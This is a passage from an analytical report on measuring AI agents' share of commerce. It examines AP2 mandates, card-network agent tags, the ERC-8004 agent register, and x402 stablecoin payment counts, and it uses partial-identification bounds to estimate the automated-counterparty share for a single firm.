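Even a full set of these records would not show whether the buyer was an AI-run firm. Two catering companies might use the same shopping agent and kind of card. At the first, a manager plans the menus, picks the suppliers and tells the agent what to order. At the second, an AI system does all of this, and an employee approves an open mandate for $20,000 once a month. Both companies' requests would carry the same web address and paying tag, and both sets of mandates would begin with a person's approval.

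AP2's glossary defines the user as the human who starts the task and provides the financial authority. That makes sense for shopping, but it puts a person at the start of every chain, even when that person approves whatever the AI system proposes. The approval shows who is answerable for the money, but not whether the employee considered the menus, the suppliers or the alternatives. The tests for rubber-stamping described earlier would need the company's cooperation.

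The open mandate might offer a clue, since $20,000 a month with few conditions leaves the agent a lot of freedom, but a busy manager who had already settled the menus might sign an equally broad one. Version 0.2 also doesn't cover one agent passing its mandate to another, so it provides no standard way to record that an AI-run firm's main system hired a separate agent to do the shopping.

Knowing the buying firm's name would help more, because an investigator could then look for other evidence about the firm. *Cloudflare just launched a permanent ID tool and wallet for AI shopping* (Roberts, 2026) describes a new Cloudflare tool that provides an identity in the form of a permanent web address, which a user can assign to several agents. A supplier could then recognize 40 agents as belonging to one customer. But the tool also lets users remain pseudonymous. If a firm could give each of its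 40 agents a different pseudonym, it would look like 40 small customers, and trade within a group of firms would be hard to detect.

### The missing seller

The protocols give sellers information about buyers because they were designed to solve sellers' problems. Shops want to know whether they can trust an unfamiliar agent, and banks want to know whether the cardholder will dispute the payment. Buyers mostly have the same questions about sellers as they did before AI agents, such as whether the shop is genuine and will deliver.

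Under AP2, a shop may be "agentic", meaning that a large language model handles its communications. But the shop's entry in the mandate has fields only for an identifier, a name and an optional website. The mandates would look the same whether the café's agent haggled with an AI salesperson or filled in an ordinary web form.

Adding a field for agentic shops would solve only part of the problem, because a family-owned shop might use an AI salesperson while the family makes every important decision, and an AI-run firm might sell through a plain web page that uses no language model. Banks normally check who owns a business before letting it take card payments, but an AI-run firm can have ordinary owners.

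As a result, a firm can use these records to count some of its sales to agents, but not to find out how many of its suppliers are automated. No one can use them to test for a trading cluster among AI-run firms.

Even for sales, the paying tag would give only a rough count of automated counterparties. Suppose a shop receives 1,000 orders. Registered agents place 200 of them with the paying tag, but the customer approved the final cart in 120 of those cases. Agents that don't sign their requests place another 50 with nobody present, and a subscription script places 30. The paying tag gives a share of 20%. The automated-counterparty share is 16%, counting the 80 tagged orders that nobody approved, the 50 from unsigned agents and the 30 from the script. The two figures are close only because the errors partly cancel, and with other numbers the tag's share could be far too high or far too low.

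The café's grinder purchase is a borderline case. The owner chose the product and the maximum price, while the agent chose the shop and the day. A statistician would have to decide whether that counts as a person choosing the transaction, and the decision could change the result for any shop with many such customers.

The protocols also don't cover every kind of payment. AP2 began with payments such as credit and debit cards, and its developers plan to add bank transfers later. Firms usually pay their large suppliers by bank transfer after receiving an invoice. A restaurant's card records might include hundreds of small purchases but omit its rent, its meat supplier and its new kitchen, so using card data to estimate AI-run counterparties' share of its trade by value could be badly misleading. Some agents also pay in digital currency through x402 (covered in a later section), which leaves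 a different kind of record.

Unlike the tag on futures orders, these signatures are voluntary, and the records are spread across thousands of shops, several payment companies and the firms that screen web traffic. Visa or Mastercard could probably come closest to a full count, but each would have data only on its own cards. Even that count would be incomplete if issuers and networks don't receive the signals about agents.

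### Visits are not purchases

Figures for web traffic are easier to find than figures for purchases. Roberts reports that Stephanie Cohen, Cloudflare's chief strategy officer, put bots at around 57% of web traffic in August 2026. That figure includes every kind of bot, such as search engine crawlers, so the share from AI agents must be smaller, and the share from AI agents that are shopping must be smaller still.

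Agents can also look at far more pages than people do before buying something. Suppose an agent checks five pages at each of 12 shops before each purchase, while a person looks at four pages at each of three. If agents make 100 purchases and people make 900, agents account for 10% of purchases but 36% of page requests (6,000 out of 16,800). If agents checked 24 shops instead, their share of page requests would rise to 53% with no change in sales.

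A count of requests to shops' ordering interfaces would be more accurate, but it would still include price checks, stock checks and abandoned carts. The card networks' separate tags for browsing and paying could filter out much of this activity. Even then, one purchase may need several requests, so it is best to count completed payments.

Traffic can also understate automation. Cohen describes Amazon's Subscribe & Save, which repeats an order on a schedule, as a very basic form of agentic commerce that has existed for years. These orders may not require a visit to a web page, and they fall outside AP2, which assumes that an AI model is doing the shopping.

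The gap between a firm's share by number of transactions and its share by value may widen as agents start buying information. Cohen expects websites to sell data piecemeal, often for pennies, because bots can easily make hundreds of separate payments. An agent that buys 500 news articles at two cents each adds 500 transactions but only $10 of spending.

Most web requests carry no signature, and Meunier and Major warn that a missing signature is not evidence that the visitor is a person, a bot or someone trying to hide. An analyst who treated every unsigned visitor as human would undercount agents, especially those whose operators had a reason to avoid attention.

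### What disclosure law requires

A legal duty to identify AI agents could fill some of these gaps. Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act covers AI systems meant to interact directly with natural persons (human beings). Providers must design these systems so that those people know they are interacting with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person.

If the café owner asked a shop's AI assistant about grinders, the owner would have to be told that it was an AI. The duty would also apply if the owner's agent phoned a human salesperson. But if the owner's agent negotiated with the shop's AI assistant, there would be no human in the conversation, so this paragraph would not require disclosure. The rule therefore leaves out trade between two AI systems, which is the kind that matters most for detecting decoupling.

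The second paragraph of Article 50 may apply more widely. It requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output as artificial in a form that machines can detect, whether or not a person receives it. An agent's long email about delivery terms might therefore need a mark. It is less clear that an order consisting of a product code, a quantity and a price would count as generated text. A mark would show that an AI system wrote the message, but not whether the buyer was a person, a conventional company or an AI-run firm.

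Article 50 also doesn't require a company to keep a list of transactions, report them to an authority, or announce that AI systems make its business decisions. The closest requirements are the American and European rules for financial markets described earlier, and neither set applies when an AI-run bakery buys flour from an AI-run mill.

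## ERC-8004, a public register of AI agents

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering AI agents on public blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain together and anyone can read. Selling agents can register as easily as buying agents, so ERC-8004, unlike the card and shopping protocols, could identify agents on both sides of a sale. An outsider could look up a firm's suppliers and customers without the firm's help, as long as those agents had registered and the entries were genuine. Most entries currently don't even list a service, and nobody knows how many agents have never registered.

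People from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed ERC-8004 in August 2025, according to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026). It went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026 and now runs on more than 20 networks. The register consists of programs that anyone can use. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number, and the Reputation Registry stores feedback. A third program, the Validation Registry, would record independent checks of an agent's work, but its developers withdrew it for redesign.

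### How an agent registers

Suppose a company that sells weather forecasts wants to register its forecasting agent on Base, a low-cost network connected to Ethereum.

1. The company sends a request to the Identity Registry from its blockchain account and pays a small fee. The program issues a token with the next free number, and whoever holds the token owns the identity.
2. The company adds a link to a registration file. It can do this later, or never.
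3. The file gives the agent's name, a description, the web addresses of its services and any identities on other networks. It can also say whether the agent accepts digital currency through the x402 protocol.
4. The agent's payment address is at first the owner's own. To change it, the company needs a signature from the new address.
5. Clients can then post a score for the agent, with up to two labels and a link to a longer review, which may include proof of payment.

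The programs check who holds the token and whether a new payment address has signed, and they don't let an agent's owner or operator rate it. Everything in the registration file is only a claim. According to Ethereum's specification, the register can't guarantee that an agent's advertised capabilities work or are harmless. An owner can prove control of a listed web domain, but CryptoSlate reports that this step is optional. The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) left it to users to check the domain.

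Registration doesn't test whether an AI model is involved, so a fixed script or a person who does all the trading by hand can register as a "trading agent". One participant in *ERC-8004*, the developers' discussion thread about the standard, distinguishes a service that returns data on request from an agent that makes financial decisions for someone, but the register gives both the same kind of entry.

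### How many entries have an agent behind them

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all registrations and feedback on three networks from launch to May 13, 2026. They found 173,473 identities and tried to fetch the registration file for each one with a link.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identities | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
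| Never had a link to a file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Share owned by the top 1% of wallets | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The third row counts services that the files declare, so the share with a working service is probably lower. The researchers also applied a stricter test, which required a relatively complete file and some upkeep by the owner after setup. About 1,500 identities, or 0.9%, passed. This test may be too harsh, since an agent can work for months without anyone editing its file.

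Ownership figures are hard to interpret. On Ethereum, just 446 transactions created 48% of all identities, which suggests mass production. But a single account can hold identities for many separate services. For example, a contract belonging to the platform Olas holds identities for 605 services. On BNB Smart Chain, ownership looks widely spread, yet copies of two templates make up most of the usable descriptions. Those copies could belong to thousands of customers of the same platform, or to one operator with thousands of wallets.

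*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a later and broader count of 386,665 identities on 26 networks on August 3, 2026, with 62% on BNB Smart Chain. Its totals for Ethereum (29,172) and Base (40,591) are lower than those from May, probably because the paper used an index that omits some entries. OB-David's forum post, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, counted about 34,000 identities on Ethereum in June.

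Jin and colleagues also looked for signs of activity among the 20,922 identities that advertise a service using the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. They sampled 746 of these on three networks and traced them to 605 wallets, of which 445 (74%) had sent at least one successful transaction since the start of the year. That share is far higher than the 0.9% above, but only about 5% of all identities advertise such a service. The researchers caution that a transaction doesn't prove an agent initiated it. Where an identity had no separate agent wallet, they used the owner's account, which a person may use for other things.

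Evidence of agents dealing with each other is even scarcer. OB-David found that about 95% of identities on Ethereum had no recorded client and that registered agents rarely rated one another. Most ratings came from ordinary blockchain accounts, which could belong to people or to unregistered software. A reply to the post points out that agents may also deal with each other without leaving a trace on the blockchain. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a study of the register by Mafrur and Khusumanegara that also found many registrations but little activity.

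### Manufactured feedback

Each rating links a client to an agent, so honest and complete ratings would give an outsider a rough map of who deals with whom. The existing ratings can't serve this purpose. Xiong and colleagues found that at least 98.7% of the records on each network had neither proof of payment nor a reference to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had sent any payment of the type that x402 uses. Some of the others may have tried a free service or paid in another way, but the records contain no evidence of this.

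The researchers also looked for Sybil attacks, in which one person poses as many. They traced where each reviewer's account got its first funds and grouped accounts with a common source. The flagged shares in the table are uncertain because this method can wrongly flag strangers who funded their accounts from the same exchange, and can miss a manipulator who uses several sources.

The reviewers' behaviour is more convincing evidence. In one case on Base, a single operator funded 80 accounts through the same contract. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 never sent another transaction. An analyst who treated ratings as purchases would count 80 customers and 800 deals, and could mistake the accounts for a trading cluster.

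Fake ratings are also very cheap, at a median cost of $0.0027 each on Base. A single one can be enough to change an agent's average, because the program accepts almost any number as a score. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one more rating of

v = (n + 1)t − nm

moves the average to any target t. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, so one rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero.

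Singh recommends using only feedback that comes from known clients or includes proof of payment. That would make the ratings more reliable but leave very few of them, since at most 0.6% of the records on any of the three networks include such proof.

### Why sellers outnumber buyers in the payment data

Jin and colleagues also counted 11.64 million completed x402 payments on Base over 30 days. The payments totaled $639,049, an average of about 5.5 cents, and involved 16,892 buyers and 84,314 sellers.

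There were five sellers for every buyer. Buyers made an average of 689 payments each, and sellers received an average of 138. Each of the 84,314 sellers received money from at least one buyer, so there were at least that many different buyer–seller pairs, and the average buyer paid at least five different sellers.

Sellers may outnumber buyers because an agent gathering information buys a little from many suppliers. The gap may also arise because each "seller" is a blockchain address, and one company can use a separate address for each service or customer. If 8,000 companies controlled all 84,314 receiving addresses, and each buyer had only one address, there would be about twice as many buyers as selling companies. The published totals don't show which explanation is right.

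Jin and colleagues did not match the payments to identities, so their data do not show how much of this trade involved registered agents. Xiong and colleagues tried to match payments to agents in their own data but often could not, because several agents may share one payment address and some payments pass through an escrow account, which holds the money until the job is done. On Base, 669 feedback records included a code identifying an x402 payment, and 668 of those payments had gone to the same escrow account. None of the addresses that the escrow later paid matched an agent's declared payment address. The agents to which the researchers could attribute payments received a median of $0.70 and a mean of $16.74.

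### Unregistered agents and empty identities

Marking a counterparty as automated because it has an entry in the register would miss AI agents that never register and wrongly include people and firms that hold an identity with no working agent behind it. TRM Labs, a blockchain analytics company, uses registration as a test of agency.

Let T be the true share of a firm's counterparties that are automated, r the fraction of those that are on the register, and f the fraction of the other counterparties that are on it. The measured share is then

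M = rT + f(1 − T).

Suppose a firm has 200 suppliers and buys once from each. Sixty are automated, and 15 of these are registered. Of the other 140, seven hold empty identities on the register. The share measured from the register would be 11% (22 out of 200), but the true share is 30%. If another 30 of the automated suppliers registered the next month, the measured share would rise to 26% even though the firm's trade hadn't changed.

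An analyst who knew r and f could correct the result, since T = (M − f)/(r − f). But estimating them would require a sample of counterparties known independently to be automated or not, and no such sample seems to exist. The two fractions could also vary widely between industries. Registration is voluntary, so an operator wanting to avoid attention could stay off the register, and anyone wanting to look like a busy network of agents could create hundreds of identities.

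Counting identities can also overstate the number of counterparties. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal to link identities across networks, notes that an agent on five networks has five unrelated identity numbers. An owner can list them all in the registration file, but only 0.4% of the identities that Xiong and colleagues studied listed a presence on more than one main network.

### From an agent to a legal firm

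Even if every agent were registered accurately, an outsider might not be able to tell which company each one worked for. The standard registration file has no field for the legal name of the firm responsible, and the owner on record is just a blockchain account. The owner can also sell the identity, and its past ratings then pass to the buyer. Payment records may not identify the company either. One participant in the developers' thread describes companies whose funds are held by a regulated custodian. The custodian's key signs the payments, so the agent's financial history builds up under that key.

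Developers have suggested several remedies. One would add the authorizer's signature to each of an agent's transactions. Another, the draft standard ERC-8226, would record who had delegated authority to the agent, for how long and up to what amount. Someone would still have to identify the legal person behind the authorizing account.

A register of legal entities could supply that information. Legal Entity Identifiers (LEIs) are 20-character codes that regulators introduced after the 2008 financial crisis to identify the parties to financial transactions. The European trading reports described earlier use them to identify corporate clients. Before issuing a code, an approved organization checks the applicant's details against sources such as a national company register. The public record can also include the firm's parent companies. A verifiable LEI (vLEI) is a digital credential that lets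 a firm, or a person acting for it, prove its identity by signing.

ERC-8004 lists individual agents with almost no checks on who runs them. The LEI system verifies firms but doesn't list their agents. To connect the two, the weather company could use its vLEI to sign a statement that a particular agent on Base acts for it, and link to the statement from the agent's registration file. The signature matters because anyone could paste a well-known company's LEI into a file. The company would also need a way to cancel the statement if it sold the agent's identity.

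An analyst could use such statements to group agents by firm, then use records of parent companies to separate trade between independent firms from trade within a corporate group. For example, if an airline's purchasing agent bought fuel from a sister company's sales agent every day, the two would look like a small trading cluster because they have the same owner.

Many small firms have no LEI because they do no business that requires one. An AI-run firm could obtain one the same way any other company does, since the checks cover whether the firm legally exists but not whether people or AI systems make its decisions.

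## Counting agent payments made over x402

x402 is an agent payment protocol that lets software pay for something as part of an ordinary web request. Most of the payments appear on public blockchains, so anyone can count them without help from the buyer, the seller or a card network. They also appear whether or not either side has registered an agent under ERC-8004. Several organizations have published totals, but these differ widely, and the ledger doesn't show whether an AI agent made any particular payment.

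The name x402 comes from status code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's engineers reserved in 1997 for a time when paying for web pages would be routine. Visa attributes the long delay in using the code partly to fixed card fees, which made very small payments uneconomic. Harvey, in *Who Pays the Agent?*, a report for the crypto trading firm Keyrock, puts the fee at about 30 cents and finds that 76% of x402 activity falls below that amount. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase built x402, which launched in May 2025. The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, has since set up an x402 Foundation to govern it.

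### How a payment works

Suppose the weather company from the previous section charges one cent for a forecast. Coinbase's *How it works* describes a sequence like this:

1. A program asks the company's server for a forecast.
2. The server replies that payment is required and gives the price, the address to pay and the forms of payment it accepts.
3. The program signs an authorization to transfer one cent and repeats its request with the authorization attached.
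4. The server asks a facilitator, usually an outside company, to check the authorization.
5. If it is valid, the server produces the forecast and asks the facilitator to settle the payment.
6. The facilitator submits the authorization to the blockchain and pays the network fee. The cent moves from the program's account to the weather company's.
7. The server sends the forecast.

x402 payments are nearly always in USDC, a digital token that Circle issues and backs with dollars. According to Cloudflare, the facilitator never holds the funds, and a server can accept payments without one. However, most published counts rely on lists of known facilitators.

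The authorization contains the payer's address, the recipient's address and the amount. Xiong and colleagues explain that it also contains a time limit and a single-use number, which prevents anyone from submitting it twice. When the facilitator submits it, the USDC program records the transfer and marks the number as used. The request for the forecast and the server's reply travel over the web and are not recorded on the ledger. Other services use the same kind of authorization, so even a payment's use of x402 has to be inferred.

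### Four buyers, one kind of record

Suppose four buyers each pay the weather company one cent. One is an AI agent that has decided it needs a forecast to plan a delivery route, one is a script that fetches a forecast every hour, one is a developer testing new software, and one is a person who tapped a button in an app. The ledger would show four addresses sending one cent each, in the same format. The person is a realistic buyer, since Cloudflare lists human-operated apps among the protocol's possible clients, alongside AI agents and other programs.

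In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) makes the same point about scheduled jobs, load tests and people paying themselves. The protocol doesn't require an AI model. A signature proves that the signer had the account's private key, and a ten-line script can use a key as well as an AI agent can.

Like the agent register, the ledger doesn't name the business behind an account. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls this business the operator and distinguishes it from the payer, whose account signs the authorization, and the facilitator, which submits it. One operator may control accounts on both sides of a payment.

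The weather company's web logs might contain an agent's signature, if the agent uses one of the identity protocols described earlier, or show that 500 requests came from the same cloud server. But those logs are private, so the published totals rely on the ledger and on guesses about what different buyers' payments look like.

### A month worth $24 million, $3 million or $1.6 million

The best-known disagreement is over a single 30-day period. Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* cites a Bloomberg report of $24 million in payments by AI agents, a figure Bloomberg attributed to x402.org, the protocol's website. The report was apparently Bloomberg Law's *Stablecoin Firms Bet Big on AI Agent Payments That Barely Exist* (March 7, 2026). Using ledger data from the analytics firm Allium, Levine found about $3 million in payments for the same period. A filter designed by Lucas Shin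 of Artemis, another analytics firm, cut the total to $1.6 million.

Allium's *x402*, the guide to its data, describes a register of facilitators and treats the sender of each transfer as a buyer of access to an online service and the recipient as the seller, so Allium's figure has a traceable basis. The source of the $24 million is less clear, as is the month it covers. Splunk's *The Agent Economy* also gives $24 million for "the last thirty days", from roughly 75 million payments, but the same passage cites Coinbase's totals for the protocol's first year, which ended in May 2026. Two separate months are unlikely to have the same total, so an old figure has probably been repeated. If so, part of the gap between $24 million and $3 million may come from comparing different months.

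Artemis's filter screens for wash trades, in which someone trades with themselves to inflate the volume. Levine says it flags wallets that repeatedly paid themselves or cycled money between addresses. Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, reports that the filter flagged an average of 63.94% of payments between November 9, 2025 and February 7, 2026, and 90.21% on the highest day. Artemis doesn't publish the detailed rules because projects could use them to avoid detection. That is a sensible reason, but without the rules outsiders can't check which genuine payments the filter removes.

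Removing wash trades also does not separate agents' payments from people's. The filter would keep a person's purchase of a forecast through an app, but it might remove an AI agent's purchase from another service that belongs to its owner.

### Totals since the launch

Totals for longer periods also vary. Merit Systems' *What is x402* shows a running count from x402scan, a website that tracks the protocol. The table compares that count with four others. Each average is the total value divided by the number of payments.

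| Source | What it covers | Payments | Value | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | May 2025 to April 21, 2026, without identified wash trades and tests | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |
| Ling and colleagues | Base only, September 17, 2025 to June 23, 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | 32 cents |
| Harvey | All x402 payments to the report's date | 176 million | $73 million | 41 cents |
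| Merit Systems | All payments on x402scan to August 8, 2026 | 200.2 million | $52.9 million | 26 cents |
| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents |

Visa's figures come from Artemis, its partner in a study that Visa paid for. Visa writes that the average payment is "a fraction of a cent", but its own totals contradict this. Visa may mean the median payment, which can be far below the average when a few transfers are large.

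Harvey attributes the whole $73 million to agents. Coinbase, Tempo and Virtuals, which all have an interest in agent payments, collaborated on the report. Even so, Harvey concedes that the machine economy "just isn't doing commerce yet".

Databases can build in the same assumption. Dune's *Agentic payments* describes a dataset that identifies x402 payments by known facilitators and transfer patterns, then classes them all as commerce between businesses, with "high" confidence. Many analysts could query the dataset without reading how it classifies payments. It would count payments from all four of the weather company's customers as agentic, including those from the person with the app.

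### The effect of the counting rule

Ling and colleagues show that the total value of x402 payments depends heavily on the rule for counting them. They counted a payment only if the USDC program recorded a signed authorization and a facilitator on a public list had submitted it, which gave a total of $44.1 million on Base. Without the facilitator list, the total was $772 million. Counting every USDC transfer sent by any address that had ever submitted such an authorization gave $42.3 billion, because those addresses also handle large transfers unrelated to x402.

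Dropping the list added 3.6 million payments to the original 136.7 million, an increase of under 3%, but made the total value more than 17 times as large. The extra payments averaged about $204. A count of payments can therefore look reliable even when most of the value recorded with it comes from other kinds of transactions.

Bitquery, a company that sells blockchain data, used a deliberately broad counting rule in *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026). It counted signed USDC payments on five networks in August 2026 and found 18.3 million, worth $2.59 billion. One contract that moves USDC between blockchains accounted for 88% of the value. Without it, the total was $317 million.

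Bitquery then identified agents by payment size, assuming that they pay fractions of a cent while people pay dollars. About 71% of the payments were small enough to count as agent payments. Bitquery puts their value at about $57,000, but this seems to cover only Polygon, where 5.7 million payments of exactly one cent add up to that amount. A single wallet on Base, which paid around 0.7 cents about three times a second, would add tens of thousands of dollars. The corrected figure would still be a tiny part of $2.59 billion.

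The result is also sensitive to the cut-off. Bitquery notes that a cut-off just below one cent would have excluded all 5.7 million of those Polygon payments, out of the roughly 13 million it attributed to agents.

A narrow counting rule can leave out most payments. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) examined one x402 contract on Base and counted 432,913 settlements worth $130,171 up to September 1, 2026. Most of that value came from one day of circular transfers. The count is careful, but most x402 payments don't pass through that contract. Broader counts can also miss payments. Hodge notes that some sellers combine several purchases into one settlement. Circle describes the payment method as flexible, so a buyer and seller could use x402 without leaving a USDC record.

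### TRM's estimate of the agents' share

Hodge went furthest in trying to separate agents from other buyers. Hodge began with $52.7 million in 198.9 million settlements through known facilitators, then removed payments that were probably not commerce: addresses paying themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and payments to sellers with fewer than ten distinct buyers. This left $25.62 million, about half the original value.

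Two tests were then used to identify agents in the remaining payments. Under the permissive test, a payer counted as an agent if a facilitator had submitted its payments, the payments averaged less than a dollar, and the amounts varied. These payers accounted for 7.5% of the screened value, or about $1.9 million. The strict test also required that the pattern last for months and that the payer had either registered under ERC-8004 or paid more than one seller. Payers that met the strict test accounted for 0.6%, or about $150,000.

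The results are 3.6% and 0.3% of the original $52.7 million. Hodge also reports that agents moved only about $5,000–11,000 a month during 2026. That range seems to refer to the strict test, because $1.9 million over the 16 months since launch would average about $120,000 a month.

Each rule can produce both false positives and false negatives. Hodge acknowledges the problem of agents that pay a fixed price, and the table lists other cases that the rules could misclassify.

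| Rule | What it could wrongly exclude | What it could wrongly keep |
|---|---|---|
| No address pays itself | A test of a real service by its owner's agent | Payments between two addresses with the same owner |
| No bulk flow from one or two payers | A supplier with one large customer | A load test spread over several addresses |
| At least ten buyers per seller | A new or specialized seller | A seller whose owner created ten buying addresses |
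| Average payment under $1 | An agent that buys $5 market reports | A script that makes small payments |
| Varying amounts | An agent that keeps using one fixed-price service | A script whose bill depends on how much data it requests |
| Activity over several months | An agent that gets a new wallet for each task | A script that runs every night |
| ERC-8004 registration or more than one seller | An unregistered agent with one supplier | A script that buys both weather and traffic data |

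The rule about varying amounts probably matters most. Its rationale is that a real agent explores different services, while a script keeps buying the same one at the same price. But sellers usually set the prices. If the weather company charges one cent for every forecast, an AI agent that buys only these forecasts will pay one cent every time, however carefully it decides when to buy. Hodge calls the rule a deliberate choice and accepts that many of today's agents may be single-purpose and look like scripts.

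So 7.5% is not really an upper limit, although Hodge presents the two tests as bounds. If every payer that passed the permissive test was an agent, and single-purpose agents also made a tenth of the other $23.7 million in payments, the agents' total would be $4.3 million, or 17% of the screened value. The 0.6% figure is not a firm minimum either, because a script that had bought from two services at varying prices since January could pass the strict test. Registration would not rule it out, since scripts can register too.

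Two reasonable methods can treat the same payments very differently. Bitquery counted the one-cent payments on Polygon as agent payments because they were small, but under Hodge's rules their identical price would count against them. The busy wallet on Base made 13.2 million payments at 183,820 different prices, so it easily meets the requirement for varying amounts, but it sent them all to one address. Hodge's screens would probably remove it as a bulk flow before either test was applied. The wallet could belong to an AI agent that uses one service heavily, a script with usage-based billing, or an operator moving money between its own accounts.

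The screens also make drift harder to detect. If two AI-run firms bought only from each other, each would be a seller with one buyer, and the screens would discard their trade as unlikely to be commerce, even though the decoupling reading is about this kind of trade. Relaxing the screens would restore that trade, but also the load tests and self-dealing that the screens were meant to remove.

TRM sells ledger analysis, so Hodge's conclusion that agent payments will need new kinds of monitoring suits the company. The low estimate is harder to explain as salesmanship, since a larger agent economy would presumably need more monitoring. A more serious weakness is that the post gives no exact thresholds for how much the amounts had to vary or how many months of activity were enough. It also has no sample of known agents and scripts to test against, so the error rate is unknown.

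### Who decided to pay

Measuring the automated-counterparty share sometimes doesn't require telling AI agents from scripts, because both count as automated. Payment timing can help identify automated customers. A person couldn't approve three payments a second for 52 days, so the weather company could safely mark a customer that did this as automated. A customer that pays twice a week is harder to classify, because it could be a person using an app or an agent that rarely needs a forecast.

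Measuring the same trade from the buyer's side is less useful, because an x402 server quotes its price and accepts payment without anyone at the seller approving the sale. A firm that buys 10,000 forecasts this way has an automated-counterparty share of 100% on those purchases, even if a meteorologist owns the weather company, sets its prices and writes the forecasts.

The ledger is least useful for identifying AI-run firms. Two delivery companies could make identical hourly payments to the weather company, one because a dispatcher chose the service and the other because an AI system did. Even an observer with a record of every x402 payment could not tell the two companies apart from those payments alone.

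## Estimating the share for a single firm

Card tags, agent signatures and payment ledgers each cover only part of a firm's trade. An outsider can combine them by estimating a lower and an upper limit for the automated share of each payment channel, then weighting each channel by its size. The resulting range will be very wide if the largest channel has no record of whether a person or an AI decided to buy.

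### Limits for each channel

Suppose a packaging manufacturer has sales of $50 million a year. Customers pay for 60% of this by invoice, 30% by card and 10% in stablecoins such as USDC. By value, 12% of card sales carry a tag showing that an AI agent paid. The observer thinks the tag catches between half and all of agents' card purchases, so the true share would be 12–24%. Payment patterns on the ledger suggest that agents account for 5–60% of stablecoin sales. The observer has no information about the agents' share of invoiced sales.

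If w is a channel's share of revenue, and L and U are the lower and upper limits on its automated share, the firm's automated-counterparty share A satisfies

Σ wL ≤ A ≤ Σ wU.

| Channel | Share of revenue | Automated share of the channel | Contribution to the firm's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 60% | 0–100% | 0–60 points |
| Cards | 30% | 12–24% | 3.6–7.2 points |
| Stablecoins | 10% | 5–60% | 0.5–6 points |
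| Whole firm | 100% | | 4.1–73.2% |

So the firm's share lies between 4% and 73%. Economists call it partial identification when data narrow a quantity to a range without fixing its value. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains that if some values are missing and one assumes nothing about them, the range for the fraction of interest is at least as wide as the missing share. Here the invoices account for 60 of the range's 69 percentage points.

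Another year of card tags would not help, because the tags show nothing about the invoices. Manski distinguishes identification problems like this one, which remain however large the sample is, from statistical imprecision, which shrinks as the sample grows.

Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, faced two similar problems, since most people had not taken a test and the test missed some infections. The two uncertainties add up, each weighted by the size of the group it affects. Illinois had tested only about 0.5% of its population by April 6, 2020, so without assumptions about the untested, the infection rate could have been almost anything.

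### Correcting a faulty tag

The 12–24% range for card sales comes from a standard correction for imperfect medical tests, which Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. It is the formula given earlier for the agent register,

T = (M − f) / (r − f),

where M is now the tagged share of sales, r the fraction of automated purchases that the tag catches and f the fraction of other purchases that it marks by mistake. With no false marks, 12% tagged means a true share of 12% if the tag catches everything and 24% if it catches half. For a share by value, r and f must also be fractions of value. A tag that catches most small purchases but misses the large ones could have a high catch rate by number and a low one by value.

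The paying tag is likely to produce false marks because it also covers purchases that a person has approved. In PYMNTS Intelligence's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026), a survey commissioned by a Visa company, 44% of consumers were willing to let an agent start a purchase that they would then approve. If the tag wrongly marked 5% of the manufacturer's other card sales, the true share would be 7–16%, not 12–24%.

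Small errors in f matter most when the true share is low. Edwards and colleagues give an example in which 5.3% of a group of pregnant women tested positive for HIV. The correction reduced the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. A major reason was that the study used to check the test included only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. An observer who checked the card tag against only 32 human purchases would have the same problem.

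There is little evidence on how many agents a tag would catch. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that 21 of 30 agents had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI, and that only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, had seven browsing agents and 56 students shop, book flights and use a forum on a test website. Cloudflare's bot detection caught one of the seven. A classifier that also used typing, scrolling and mouse movements detected all seven.

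These studies counted agents, not purchases, so they do not give a value for r. They suggest that assuming a tag catches at least half may be too optimistic. If the tag caught a seventh of agents' purchases by value, the manufacturer's 12% would mean a true share of 84%, and the upper limit for the whole firm would rise from 73% to 91%. A shop could estimate r for its own website by comparing the tag with a behavioural classifier, but a classifier that relies on mouse movements would miss agents that order through a programming interface.

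### Filling the gap with assumptions

An observer who can't examine the invoices could make assumptions about them. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) describes an approach that starts with the data alone, then reports how each added assumption changes the result. The table shows these steps for the manufacturer.

| Assumption about invoices | Automated share of invoices | Automated share for the firm |
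|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 4–73% |
| No more automated than stablecoin sales | 0–60% | 4–49% |
| As automated as the other sales combined | 10–33% | 10–33% |

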